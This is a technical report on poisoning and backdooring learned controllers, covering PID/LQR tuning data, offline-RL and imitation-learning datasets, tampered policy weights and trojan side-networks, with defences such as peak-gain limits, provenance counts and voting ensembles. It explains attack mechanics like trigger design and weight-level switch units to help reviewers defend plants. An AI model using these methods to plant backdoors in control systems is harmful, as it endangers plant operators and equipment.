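Even a fairly low peak gain can be dangerous. The backdoored PID cruise controller had a peak gain of only 1.46, but it crashed in every run with strong accelerations. So the reviewer should estimate the largest oscillation another party could produce, multiply it by the gain, and compare the result with the plant's safe limits.

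### When a step test is enough

In a step test, the engineer changes the target abruptly and watches the response. With a damping of 0.1, raising the tank's target by 10 centimetres would make the level overshoot by 7.3 centimetres, and the level would still be swinging by about 1.5 centimetres half an hour later. The engineer could see the problem without a frequency sweep.

Burbano and colleagues' cruise controllers might have failed a step test too. In their worked example, the attacker's rhythm had a period of about 11 seconds, and the crash came within about 15 seconds. A resonance that builds up in little more than one cycle usually shows up clearly in a step response. They didn't report a step test, but they did use Acero, a tool that searches for driving manoeuvres that cause crashes. In 30 runs on each controller, it found one crash for the PID controller and none for the LQR controller.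 At every moment, Acero chooses the action that brings the cars closest to colliding, whereas the attack first has to let the gap grow. These results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary control tests would miss the backdoor.

A step test can miss a resonance when the software turns a change in target into a gradual ramp, as many controllers do to protect equipment. A ramp that lasts about one period of the resonance barely excites it. A tank with a resonance period of about ten minutes would therefore look well behaved if its target moved over ten minutes, but an oscillating inflow would still excite the resonance.

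The other is when the resonance is narrow and makes up only a small part of the loop's response. If it has damping z and adds a peak of height c, the ripple after a step is roughly 2zc times the size of the step. With a peak of 5 and damping of 0.002, a 10-centimetre step leaves a ripple of about 2 millimetres, which sensor noise would hide. The resonance would also be slow for an attacker to use, because it takes about 1/(2πz) cycles to reach two thirds of its full size. Here that is 80 cycles, or 14 hours at the tank's rhythm.

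A frequency sweep covers both situations. The tester applies a small oscillation at one frequency after another and measures the gain at each. The frequencies must be close enough together that no peak falls between them, and the width of a peak is about 2z times its frequency. Finding any resonance with damping of 0.1 or more and a period between 1 and 100 minutes takes about 24 frequencies, or about 46 hours of testing at five cycles each. Covering damping down to 0.01 would take more than five months, so calculating the gains is the only practical way to find narrow peaks in a slow plant.

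If a supplier runs the controller on its own computers, the customer may not see the gains and has to test it with a frequency sweep. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) points out that a dishonest operator who knows the test frequencies could run a more complex controller that matches the agreed one at those frequencies but differs elsewhere. The tester should choose the frequencies at random and keep them secret. An operator can't cheat this way with a PID controller whose gains are visible, because the gains fix its response at every frequency.

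### Limiting the peak during tuning

Burbano and colleagues propose two defences that change the tuning method itself. The simpler one is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large gains to the quantity that the software minimises:

fitting error + λ (Kp² + Ki² + Kd²).

A larger λ reduces both the gains and the influence that altered records have on them. The LQR version penalizes intermediate quantities in the calculation. The team tried a range of penalties and reported the lowest peak gain that each controller reached.

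| Controller with poisoned data | Peak gain without regularisation | Peak gain with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.50 | 1.53 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.87 | 1.00 |

The last row is uncertain, because elsewhere Burbano and colleagues give 2.50 for the backdoored lane-keeping LQR controller.

Regularisation did not help the LQR cruise controller. As λ grows, its gains approach those an engineer would get by fitting a plant model to the same poisoned records, rather than shrinking to zero. Those gains can still have a sharp peak.

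Smaller gains also weaken the controller, and a PID controller with all its gains at zero does nothing. Burbano and colleagues don't report how much each penalty reduced tracking accuracy. For the tank, regularisation could even backfire, because all the damping comes from the controller. Cutting Kp and Ki to a quarter would lower the damping from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise the peak gain from 1.15 to 2.07, and the same inflow disturbance would move the level four times as far.

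The other defence limits the peak gain directly. The engineer decides how large a change to each recorded value to guard against, ε, and the highest acceptable peak gain, γ. The software then looks for the K with the lowest cost on the recorded data that also satisfies

peak gain < γ for every set of changes no larger than ε.

There are infinitely many such sets of changes. Burbano and colleagues use the matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, to replace all of these conditions with a single matrix inequality that standard software can solve. The limit then holds for any set of changes in which none exceeds ε. The method is for LQR and relies on a linear plant model.

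In the cruise-control example, the protected controller's frequency response stayed close to that of a controller tuned on clean data, and the attacker caused no crashes in several simulations. The loss of performance was therefore probably small, but the paper gives no figure for it. In general, the extra condition can't lower the cost and may raise it. A lower γ or a larger ε leaves fewer acceptable controllers, and eventually none. The calculation is also somewhat more cautious than the engineer asked for, because it limits the total size of the changes instead of each change separately, and so covers more cases.

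### Poisoning that makes the loop unstable

Poisoned tuning data can also make a controller unstable from the start, without a trigger. Russo and Proutiere simulated a flexible mechanical transmission and altered the data used to tune its controller, aiming to make the tuned controller fit the clean data as badly as possible. In the worst case, 88.9 per cent of 512 simulated loops were unstable, with changes amounting to about 20 per cent of the size of the command signal and 6 per cent of the size of the measurement signal. Adding random noise did little harm by comparison.

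When the attacker changed only the measurements, at most 0.2 per cent of loops became unstable. Russo and Proutiere therefore recommend strict checks on the recorded commands. These checks are fairly easy in a plant, because the engineer usually plans the test commands in advance and the control system keeps its own log of what it sent.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking the commands isn't enough. The attacker changes only the measurements, without a model of the plant or knowledge of the tuning method. Every linear controller that would stabilise the plant described by the false records then makes the real plant unstable.

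The reason is easiest to see with one measurement. Let x be the deviation from the target and let each step follow

x(next) = a × x + b × u.

A controller u = K × x multiplies the deviation by a + bK at every step, so the loop is stable only if a + bK lies between −1 and 1. If the false records describe a plant with a + δ in place of a, the engineer picks K so that a + δ + bK lies between −1 and 1. The real factor is smaller by δ, and the range is 2 wide, so a shift of 2 or more always puts the real factor outside it. Digge and colleagues prove the same for plants with many measurements, and show that a smaller uniform shift leaves at least one controller that works on both plants.

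In a tank, a shift of 2 would be easy to notice. When the flows are in balance, the level should stay where it is, so a is 1. The false records would have to show a 1-centimetre deviation becoming 3 centimetres ten seconds later, then 9, then 27, or else flipping between 1 centimetre above the target and 1 centimetre below at every reading. Neither pattern would match the flow meter readings. In the team's simulation of a chemical batch reactor, the false measurements also grew exponentially and moved far from the true ones within a few steps. Checking that each measurement was within a plausible range would probably have caught them, although Digge and colleagues describe the attack as hard to detect because the false records form a consistent sequence.

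They also describe a simpler version for data stored as pairs, each containing one measurement and the next. The attacker changes only the later value in each pair. If the pairs come from one continuous test, every measurement except the first and last appears twice, at the end of one pair and the start of the next, so a reviewer can compare the two copies. If the pairs come from separate tests, the reviewer has no second copy to compare.

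Ordinary commissioning should catch an unstable loop, but that may be too late if the first live trial is on the real plant. A simulation based on the same false records would show a stable loop.

### Which records to protect

A reviewer who has only the data set can't be sure of detecting tampering in it. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves this for linear plants where an attacker can change some of the stored measurements in any way. The proof constructs two plants with identical records. Suppose the tank's level records are protected and its temperature records aren't. In the first plant, the historian holds the thermometer's actual readings. In the second, the thermometer reads 1 degree higher than in the first plant for every metre of liquid above it, and an attacker has subtracted that difference from the stored values. The two data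 sets are identical, so any test that uses only the data must give the same answer for both.

Two further limits follow:

- **Unprotected records can't improve a worst-case guarantee.** Every plant that fits the protected records also fits the full set, given some possible attack. An engineer who wants a guarantee against any tampering does best to ignore the unprotected measurements.
- **Hard limits need protected records.** If the tank's level records are unprotected, no controller designed from the data alone can come with a guarantee that the level stays below the overflow point. Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting every measurement that has a hard limit.

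These results assume an attacker who knows everything and can make changes of any size. They don't apply to the peak-gain limit that Burbano and colleagues propose, because it assumes that the changes are small. A reviewer can also get around the results by using knowledge of the plant that isn't in the data set, such as how the flows and the level must relate in a mass-balance check.

Plant data can be protected with encryption, authentication or a locked cabinet. For a single tuning test, the engineer could connect a separate recorder directly to the instruments, keep its file away from the historian, and compare the two copies before calculating any gains. This comparison also detects small changes that no plausibility check would find, as long as they are larger than the normal differences between the two recordings.

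Where protecting every record is too expensive, Shinohara and colleagues propose a controller that starts from the protected ones and rebuilds the rest. It is a version of data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which uses past recordings in place of a plant model. At each step, DeePC combines recorded stretches of operation so that they match the plant's recent behaviour, then chooses the commands whose predicted results are best. Their version, Secure DeePC, works in two phases:

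1. It uses only the protected records, and adds a small random signal to its commands so that the live data soon cover enough different conditions.
2. From the live data, it learns how the unprotected measurements depend on the commands and the protected measurements. It uses that relationship to recalculate what the unprotected records should have contained, which also exposes any tampering, and then continues with the complete repaired data.

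If the proof's assumptions hold, then within a finite time the controller performs as well as predictive control with an exact plant model. Those assumptions are demanding, since the plant must be linear, the recorded commands must be protected, and the live measurements must be genuine. The team tested the controller on a simulated inverted pendulum. During the first phase, it can't enforce limits on the unprotected measurements, so an independent safety system would have to do so.

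The protected measurements must also contain enough information to work out the plant's whole state. The tank's level and valve commands contain no information about the liquid's temperature, so Secure DeePC couldn't rebuild the temperature records, which would need their own protection.

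## Checking datasets for offline and imitation learning

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a neural network by getting false records into its training set, without access to the training itself. False records in a tuning test can also spoil a handful of controller gains, but a network needs far more data, often from several plants, shifts or suppliers, so an engineer can't protect all of it with one separate recorder.

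### Why a fixed dataset changes the problem

A policy trained in a simulator learns from the results of its own actions. If the tank policy shuts its valve during a high inflow, the level rises and the reward falls, and an attacker has to keep interfering to hide this. An offline learner can't test actions, so if its dataset contains records in which shutting the valve during a high inflow went well, only other records of similar states can contradict them.

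Offline learners also tend to overestimate the value of actions that the data rarely contain, because few or no records are available to correct the estimates. Conservative algorithms are designed to prevent this. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. These methods also make crude poisoning less effective. If a few false records pair a fully shut valve with a high reward, and operators almost never shut it, CQL still tends to lower the estimated value of shutting it.

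### Changing only the rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attack on learning from fixed data that edits the rewards but leaves the states and actions unchanged. The victim estimates the plant's behaviour and rewards from the data, then calculates the best policy for that estimate. The attacker, who knows the data and the method, looks for the smallest change in rewards that makes a chosen policy come out best. Such a change always exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the data contain every state-action pair at least once.

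The victim averages the rewards of all records with the same state and action. Suppose the tank's data contain 1,000 records of a command during ordinary operation and two records of the same command when the tank is cold and nearly empty. To shift the learned reward by 1, the attacker has to change the recorded rewards by a total of 1,000 in the first case and 2 in the second. Ma and colleagues replaced the whole policy and used no trigger, but the same arithmetic means that rare states, which make good triggers, can be poisoned with small changes to the data.

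They also attacked an LQR controller for a simulated vehicle, tuned on 400 records. By changing the rewards by less than 1 per cent in total, the attacker made the vehicle head for a point one unit away from its proper destination. The poisoned controller's gains are almost identical to the clean ones, and only a constant added to the command differs, so a check of its peak gain would find nothing. In the tank, the equivalent controller would respond well to disturbances but hold the tank at the wrong level, which an ordinary trial would show.

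Engineers who export plant data from the historian usually calculate the rewards afterwards, so tampering with rewards alone is mainly a risk in datasets that come with rewards attached. Recomputing those rewards exposes the tampering.

### Backdoors through the dataset alone

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, planted backdoors without changing the training process. To find a very bad action for each state, they first trained a policy on the dataset to earn as little reward as possible. They then picked 10 per cent of the records at random, added a trigger to the readings, replaced the action with that policy's action, and set the reward higher than three quarters of the clean rewards.

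In three MuJoCo tasks, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values, so each value was ordinary. In the fourth task, lane keeping in CARLA, the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1 per cent of the image. The team trained policies with nine offline algorithms. Without the trigger, performance fell by an average of 3.4 per cent. With the trigger present for 20 consecutive steps, it fell by 63.2 per cent on Hopper, 53.9 on Half Cheetah, 64.7 on Walker2D and 47.4 on the driving task. These percentages are on a scale from the deliberately bad policy to the best clean one.

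The driving figure is too high because five of the nine poisoned driving policies had hardly learned to drive. They scored below 50 even without the trigger, while the best clean policy scored 440. The other four lost about 34 per cent on average. The backdoor still explains most of the damage. When Gong and colleagues showed policies the trigger at every twentieth step, clean ones lost only 3.3 per cent across the four tasks, while poisoned ones lost 27.4 per cent.

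Altering a tenth of a plant's records would be hard for an outsider, but easy for a supplier who delivers the whole dataset.

### Attacks on conservative algorithms

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, halved the poisoning rate to 5 per cent and aimed at CQL, IQL and BCQ. They changed three things:

- **Which records to alter.** They trained their own value estimate on the clean data and chose the records that it predicted worst, because such records have the most influence on learning.
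- **The trigger.** They set one reading to its 95th percentile and left the readings that normally move with it unchanged. Every value is possible on its own, but the combination is odd.
- **The action.** They moved the recorded action a short way in the direction that lowers its value. The result is harmful but close enough to normal actions that CQL doesn't mark it down.

The table gives the returns of the poisoned CQL policies.

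| Task | No trigger | Trigger every 10th step | Every 20th step | Every 50th step | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 | 1,791 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 | 4,371 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 | 1,256 |

The attack sharply reduces performance on two tasks when the trigger appears at every tenth step, but has little effect when it appears at every fiftieth. For a tank policy that acts every ten seconds, a trigger at every tenth step means one false reading every 100 seconds, so the attacker would need lasting access to a sensor. Zhao and colleagues don't report how a clean policy performs with the same false readings, so the backdoor may not account for the whole drop in performance.

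The attack was much stronger when it altered the worst-predicted records. On Walker2D, with the trigger at every tenth step, the return was 452, compared with 2,972 when the altered records were chosen at random. Altering more records made the policy worse even without the trigger. At 10 per cent, its return on Hopper dropped from 1,941 to 937, which an acceptance test should catch. BAFFLE had the same problem in this study, with a return of 951 on Hopper, compared with about 2,000 for a clean policy.

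### Demonstrations with correct actions

All of these attacks write false actions or rewards into the data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the observations and leaves the recorded actions correct. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests this on behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation.

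The task was a car-racing game with 96-by-96-pixel images and five possible actions. The attacker added a 3-by-3-pixel red square to some images in which the demonstrator was accelerating, which was the right action in each. The square never appears with any other action, so the network learns to associate it with accelerating, which is easier than learning the shape of the road.

Adding the square to 5 per cent of the accelerating images, or 2.31 per cent of the dataset, was enough to plant the backdoor. The poisoned policies accelerated in 96.5 per cent of the images with the square, compared with 30.8 per cent for clean policies. Without the trigger, their average score was 839, compared with 841 for clean policies. A patch of grey noise, which is harder to see, triggered acceleration in 80.4 per cent of images.

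A wrong action does little harm on a straight road, so timing matters. When the attacker showed the red square at 100 random moments, the score fell only from 833 to 795. When the attacker showed it at moments when the policy was nearly certain of some other action, the score fell to about −4,700, though this average varied widely between runs. Choosing those moments requires seeing the policy's action probabilities, and few outsiders could see them in a plant. Kalra and colleagues tested one game and one learning method.

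### An industrial robot arm

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned demonstrations on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the arms remotely, and the policy learned to act from camera images. The attacker altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the set. In each one, a common workshop object lay in an area the task didn't use, and the arm dropped the part it was lifting. Unlike the racing attack, this one changes the recorded actions.

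| Arm and task | Task completed, no trigger | Attack succeeded, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting screws by colour | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, boxing parts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting screws by colour | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, boxing parts | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The attack clearly works on real arms. The claim that it doesn't harm normal performance is less well supported, because the comparison includes no clean policy, and a score of 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. Dropping a part is within the arm's speed and force limits, so safety checks on those limits would allow it.

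One defence works on the camera image while the arm is running. It uses clean demonstrations to identify which areas of the image belong to the task. Before the policy sees the image, the defence masks any other areas that strongly attract the policy's attention. In five runs of the sorting task with the trigger present, the robot finished the job every time, but the attack also succeeded once. Either the arm recovered from a drop in that run or the counts contain an error. Fine-tuning on clean data did much worse, with three or four successful attacks out of five and no completed jobs.

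Masking had little effect on the arm's speed. In ten minutes, the arm completed 32 cycles with the defence and 31 without it on a desktop graphics card, and 29 with it and 32 without it on a small onboard computer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the defence would miss a trigger attached to the parts. It also doesn't work for the tank, because the tank's four readings have no background to mask.

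### Provenance by source

The first step is to label every record with its plant, logger, shift and supplier. Gong and colleagues advise dataset owners to publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the owner released, but it doesn't help if the owner is the attacker or the records were already false when the hash was computed.

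The reviewer can also use the labels to see who controls what the policy learns in each state. Suppose a year of tank data contains 400 records with a high inflow, a low level and cold liquid, and 390 of them come from one contractor's test run. That contractor effectively decides what the policy does in that state, even if it supplied only a tiny share of the dataset. The reviewer can repeat this count for every rare combination on the list of possible triggers.

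Counting works equally well on clean-label poisoned data, but it only shows which sources to examine, so clean-label poisoned data from a trusted source will pass.

### Plausibility against plant physics

Both offline attacks replace the recorded action but keep what the plant did next. In the tank, a record altered to show a shut valve would still show a level that failed to rise by the expected 1 centimetre. If the noise in each level reading has a standard deviation of 0.6 centimetres, the noise in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.85 centimetres, so a single record is not enough to reveal the alteration. Averaging over 100 such records reduces the noise to less than 0.1 centimetres, which makes the missing rise clear. The engineer should therefore group records by command and state and average the mismatch between expected and recorded changes in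 each group.

Small changes are harder to find. If the attacker moves the recorded valve position by 5 points, the level is off by only 1 millimetre, and the engineer would need about 650 altered records in one group to see it clearly. An outflow meter would make the check more sensitive.

The CS-GBA trigger is easier to catch because it breaks the normal relationships between readings. A level reading of 2.8 metres between two of 1.5 metres would require 130 times the usual inflow. Triggers in a reading that no strict physical law constrains, such as a temperature near the inlet, are harder to rule out.

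This check is weak against clean-label data because the command and the plant's response are both genuine. In the racing images, only the patch is false, and the car moves as the recorded action implies. An attacker at the tank could briefly warm the temperature sensor whenever operators correctly shut the valve, and every reading would still be what the sensor measured. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack on a process plant.

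### Outliers in estimated value

For each record, the engineer can calculate the error between the recorded outcome and the expected one, as a learner does in training, but with a separate value estimate. A record relabelled as in Q-Incept would have a large error, because it implies that shutting the valve is worth 10 when a sound estimate is 0. The separate estimate has to come from different data, since one trained on the false records will come to match them.

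Clean records can stand out too. Records of plant upsets are among the most surprising, and they are the ones a policy most needs to learn from. CS-GBA deliberately alters records that were already surprising, so its poisoned records are mixed in with records of real upsets. Automatically deleting records that stand out is risky because it can remove real upsets, and doing so made the damage worse in Hu and colleagues' attack on learned simulators.

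General statistical screening is unreliable. Gong and colleagues tried activation clustering, which looks for a small, separate group in the network's internal signals. On the three robot tasks, only 5 to 19 per cent of the records it flagged were poisoned, which is little better than picking at random if a tenth of the records were poisoned. On the driving task, it found every poisoned record without a false alarm when the policy was trained with CQL, but found none when it was trained with BCQ.

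Checking for value outliers does little to detect clean-label poisoning, because the recorded actions are good and their rewards are correct. Imitation learning datasets also often have no rewards to check.

### Policies trained on separate portions

If only some of the data are poisoned, policies trained on different portions may disagree. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a guarantee. It divides the trajectories into portions, trains one policy on each, and has the policies vote on every action. Each trajectory is assigned to a portion based only on its own contents, so tampering with one doesn't change where the others go.

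Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one policy, so it can move at most one vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the lead is more than 2K votes, K such changes can't alter the result. Suppose 50 policies vote 40 to 10 for regulating the valve. The lead is 30, so the decision is safe against 14 additions or removals. Altering a trajectory counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers seven altered trajectories.

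In some states, the leading action wins by only a few votes. Wu and colleagues widen the margin by adding up the votes from several recent time steps. This suits a slow plant, where the right command seldom changes from one step to the next. The method assumes a discrete set of actions, so the tank's valve positions would have to be grouped into discrete settings.

The guarantee depends on the attacker altering few trajectories. BAFFLE alters 10 per cent of records at random, so practically every 1,000-step trajectory contains altered records, and all the policies could learn the same backdoor and vote for it. The robot-arm dataset is too small for the guarantee to help. When it is split into ten portions of five demonstrations each, five altered demonstrations count as ten changes, which is enough to affect every vote.

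Dividing the data by source and training a policy on each part is often more useful for a reviewer, because one dishonest source can then affect only one policy. The reviewer can run every policy on the records from every source and look for disagreement, without having to guess the trigger, because poisoned data already contain it. On a BAFFLE record, policies from clean sources should choose a different action from the recorded one. On a clean-label record, they will choose the recorded action, because it is correct. The backdoor would show only if the trigger appeared in a state that calls for a different action, and the dataset contains no such record. A reviewer could create such records by copying suspicious readings from one record into others, but would need to know which readings to copy.

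### Retraining without a suspect source

The last check is to remove a source, train again from scratch, and compare the two policies in the suspect states. Each version needs several training runs because results vary between runs. Fine-tuning the existing policy on clean data takes less compute but isn't a substitute for retraining. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned for a tenth of the original training time, performance with the trigger present recovered by at most 8.1 per cent on any of the four tasks.

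As with separate portions, the comparison can miss a clean-label backdoor unless a tester happens to show the trigger. But if only that source was poisoned, retraining without it removes the backdoor even if no one has found it. If the policy performs just as well without a doubtful source, the engineer can leave that source out.

That is harder when the source supplied nearly all the data for a rare state, like the contractor's 390 records. A policy trained without them has to extrapolate in that state, so a difference between the two policies is not evidence of tampering. The engineer then needs to get new records from a supervised plant trial or a simulator that has passed its own checks, or switch to a conventional controller whenever the plant enters that state.

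## Accepting a policy trained by a supplier

Retraining without a suspect data source requires the dataset, which an operator who buys a finished policy usually doesn't have. Suppose a supplier delivers the tank policy as a file of weights, or as a software component with the weights inside, and the operator fine-tunes it on a few weeks of site records. The operator can run the policy, read its weights and change them. But the supplier holds the simulator, reward code and training data, so the operator can't check those without the supplier's help.

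### Tampering outside the training run

A policy file can contain a backdoor even if the supplier is honest. In InfrectroRL, one of two attacks in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, the attacker takes a policy that somebody else trained properly, changes some of its weights and republishes it, for instance on a model-sharing site under a name close to the original. Changing the weights takes minutes on a graphics processor and needs no training, validation or test data.

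The altered weights turn one unit in each layer into a switch. A unit is a node that adds up its weighted inputs and, in the usual design, outputs the sum only if it is positive. The first layer's switch depends only on the inputs that make up the trigger and outputs almost nothing until they take the trigger's values. The later layers amplify its signal until the policy chooses the target action.

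The other attack, TrojanentRL, uses the tampered rollout buffer that the earlier reward checks were meant to catch. The study compares both attacks with TrojDRL and BadRL, which poison the training run, using 150 episodes of each of six Atari games. The table gives attack success rates.

| Game | InfrectroRL | TrojanentRL | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99.3% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
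| Breakout | 99.9% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 89.9% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 31.3% | 32.9% | 49.8% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 23.5% | 26.8% | 99.8% |
| Seaquest | 100% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

InfrectroRL's result is strong. TrojanentRL does about as well as TrojDRL, but on three games it takes the target action in less than a third of triggered states. Part of that may be chance, since those games have only four to six possible moves and the study doesn't report how often a clean policy takes the target action. TrojDRL and BadRL also did much worse on some of these games than in their own papers, which may make InfrectroRL and TrojanentRL look better by comparison. Two existing defences that repaired TrojDRL's policies on three of the games failed to repair InfrectroRL's on any of them.

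Without the trigger, InfrectroRL's policies kept 85 to 100 per cent of a clean policy's score. The study also offers a theorem on how little the attack needs to cost. When the trigger is absent, the altered policy behaves like the original with the switch units removed, and for a simple network the loss of return has a limit:

|J(π) − J(πₚ)| ≤ 2 r_max [ γδ / (1 − γ)² + B / (σ(1 − γ)) ].

J(π) is the original policy's return, and J(πₚ) is its return with the units removed. The largest reward is r_max, δ measures how much removing the units changes the plant's state transitions, B is the size of the removed weights, and σ is the randomness in the policy's actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, but the limit's first term alone exceeds 100 once δ is above about 0.005. The limit is therefore too loose to be much use, and the argument for stealth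 depends on the measured scores.

The attack can leave first-layer units with weights of exactly zero on most inputs, which is suspicious because ordinary training hardly ever produces exact zeros. For a tank policy with four readings, an engineer can check every first-layer weight by hand. However, the zeros won't be there if the trigger uses all four readings, and an attacker could probably replace them with tiny values. Comparing the file with the original developer's copy is more reliable because it shows every changed weight.

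### Components that put the backdoor back

Retraining from scratch or switching to a different network design doesn't remove TrojanentRL's backdoor if the operator keeps using the tampered buffer. The buffer can alter stored readings, actions and rewards.

An operator who trains with other tools never runs the supplier's buffer. The risk arises when the supplier delivers training software with the policy, or when both parties download the same public library. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* argues that teams rarely modify such components, because small changes to training code can spoil the results. Attackers have tampered with machine-learning software before. In the torchtriton incident, which did not involve control policies, somebody published a malicious package under the name of a component that PyTorch, a widely used library, downloads automatically.

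A learned simulator, often called a world model, can also pass a backdoor to a policy trained on it. In *When the World Lies* (2026), a victim trains a controller on a poisoned world model with an ordinary training recipe. On a simulated four-legged robot, the trigger drove 8 of the 12 action values to within 0.2 of the attacker's target. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes a world model whose predictions collapse unless the policy takes the target action, much as Daze penalizes other actions in a hand-written simulator. Retraining in-house on the supplier's world model is therefore not independent of the supplier.

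### A second network beside the first

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, add a small network next to the controller without changing the controller's weights. Their simulated robot monitors stock in a shop and drives on two independently powered wheels. The controller reads the robot's position and heading and the coordinates of its goal, and outputs two wheel speeds. The added network reads the same five inputs and outputs one number, m. The software then multiplies both wheel speeds by m.

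Normally m is close to 1 and has almost no effect. In one version, the attacker trained m to be 0 inside a 20-centimetre square around the charging station, which stops the robot just short of the charger. In the other, m is 10 inside that square, which makes the robot lurch forward. On the tank, applying an m of 0 to the outlet valve's opening would shut the valve.

Inside the square, m moved on average 90 per cent of the way to its harmful value in one version and 93 per cent in the other. Outside, it strayed by 1.1 and 3.4 per cent of its range. The 3.4 per cent is a larger error than it looks, because m ranges from 1 to 10 in that version, so it was off by about 0.3 on average. Most of that error probably comes from the edge of the square, where m is already rising. An engineer who logged wheel speeds near the charger might notice the deviation.

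Younesi and colleagues point out that a hand-written rule could do the same job but would be easier to find in a code audit. Their network contains no readable rule. It is still easy to see in the architecture:

- **Size.** The declared controller has 100,098 weights and the added network has 4,609, so the file is about 5 per cent too big.
- **Structure.** A diagram of the calculation shows a second branch from the same inputs, and a multiplication where it joins the first. The branch also uses a different activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its sum.

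A supplier could call the branch a speed limiter, which real controllers do contain. The reviewer can then run the branch alone at each point on a grid. On a floor four metres square, a grid with 10-centimetre spacing has about 1,700 points, at least four of them inside the trigger square. The attacker in this study may also get in through a software update, so the operator needs to repeat the inspection for each new version.

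A determined supplier wouldn't put the backdoor in a separate branch. For *BACKDOORL*'s robot contests, Wang and colleagues combined the winning and losing behaviours in a single network because they thought an explicit switch between two policies would be too easy to detect. Inspecting that network's structure would show nothing unusual.

### Learning a backdoor from a supplied agent

SCAB, the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse*, uses a third party's agent that practises with the customer's policy. The agent usually plays well, but occasionally it makes the trigger moves, such as doing nothing for four steps, and checks what the policy does next. If the policy responds with the target actions, the agent deliberately plays badly for a while so that the policy collects extra reward. The attack does not change the policy's reward code.

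In a plant, the agent might be a supplied controller for the upstream unit. Whenever the tank policy shut its valve after a certain inflow pattern, the upstream controller would keep the inflow easy to handle for the next hour. Nobody appears to have tried this on a process plant.

The headline success rate of more than 90 per cent comes from one of the 12 combinations of game, learning algorithm and network in the main experiments. With trigger moves injected at a rate of 3 per cent, success ranged from 39.0 to 91.3 per cent in networks with memory and from 31.4 to 67.3 per cent in networks that saw only the last ten frames. A tank policy that reads only present values could hardly learn a trigger of this kind.

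*Fox in the Henhouse* describes the training curves as hard to tell from clean ones. In one Pong setting, though, the victim's return against an ordinary opponent fell from 18.9 to 15.3, a drop that a customer with a clean baseline could notice. Practising with a variety of opponents didn't stop the attack.

The supplied agent has to track its own reward and switch between behaviours, which the paper acknowledges is slightly more than a plain neural network can do. A customer who accepts only plain networks, with no accompanying code, would block this version of the attack. It would also help to log the supplied agent's performance and check whether it drops after particular moves by the learner, as it would if the agent were losing deliberately.

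### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor intact

Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts each weight w according to how the error on the site data changes with it:

w ← w − η × ∂(error)/∂w,

where η is a small step size. Suppose one unit outputs zero for every record from the site and becomes active only when the trigger appears. Slightly changing its weights has no effect on the error for any record, so the derivative is zero and the weights stay where they are. InfrectroRL's switch is close to this case. Many training programs also shrink all weights a little at each step, but with a step size of 0.0001 and a common shrinkage setting of 0.01, even 100,000 steps would reduce them by only about 10 per cent.

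Site data rarely contain the trigger. If the trigger is cold liquid with a high inflow and a low level, a summer's records from the tank may include no such state, and fine-tuning on them would then have no examples that correct the policy's response to it. Fine-tuning still disturbs most backdoors, because they share weights with normal behaviour. How much of a backdoor survives depends on the attack and has to be measured.

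### Measured survival in control policies

Such measurements exist for control policies, but only for games, simulated robots and robot arms. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their victim policies on 1,000 normal games. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports 128,000 further training steps against normal players in the game Surround. The table gives win rates for the robot contests and average returns for Surround, where the opponent spent 30 per cent of its steps on the trigger.

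| Test | No trigger | Trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race, two-legged robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Blocking game | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo wrestling | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |
| Surround | 9.0 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning recovered between a fifth and two thirds of the lost performance in four tests, but it made the two-legged racers perform worse. In Surround, the trigger still worked 69.5 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, down from 83.2 per cent before.

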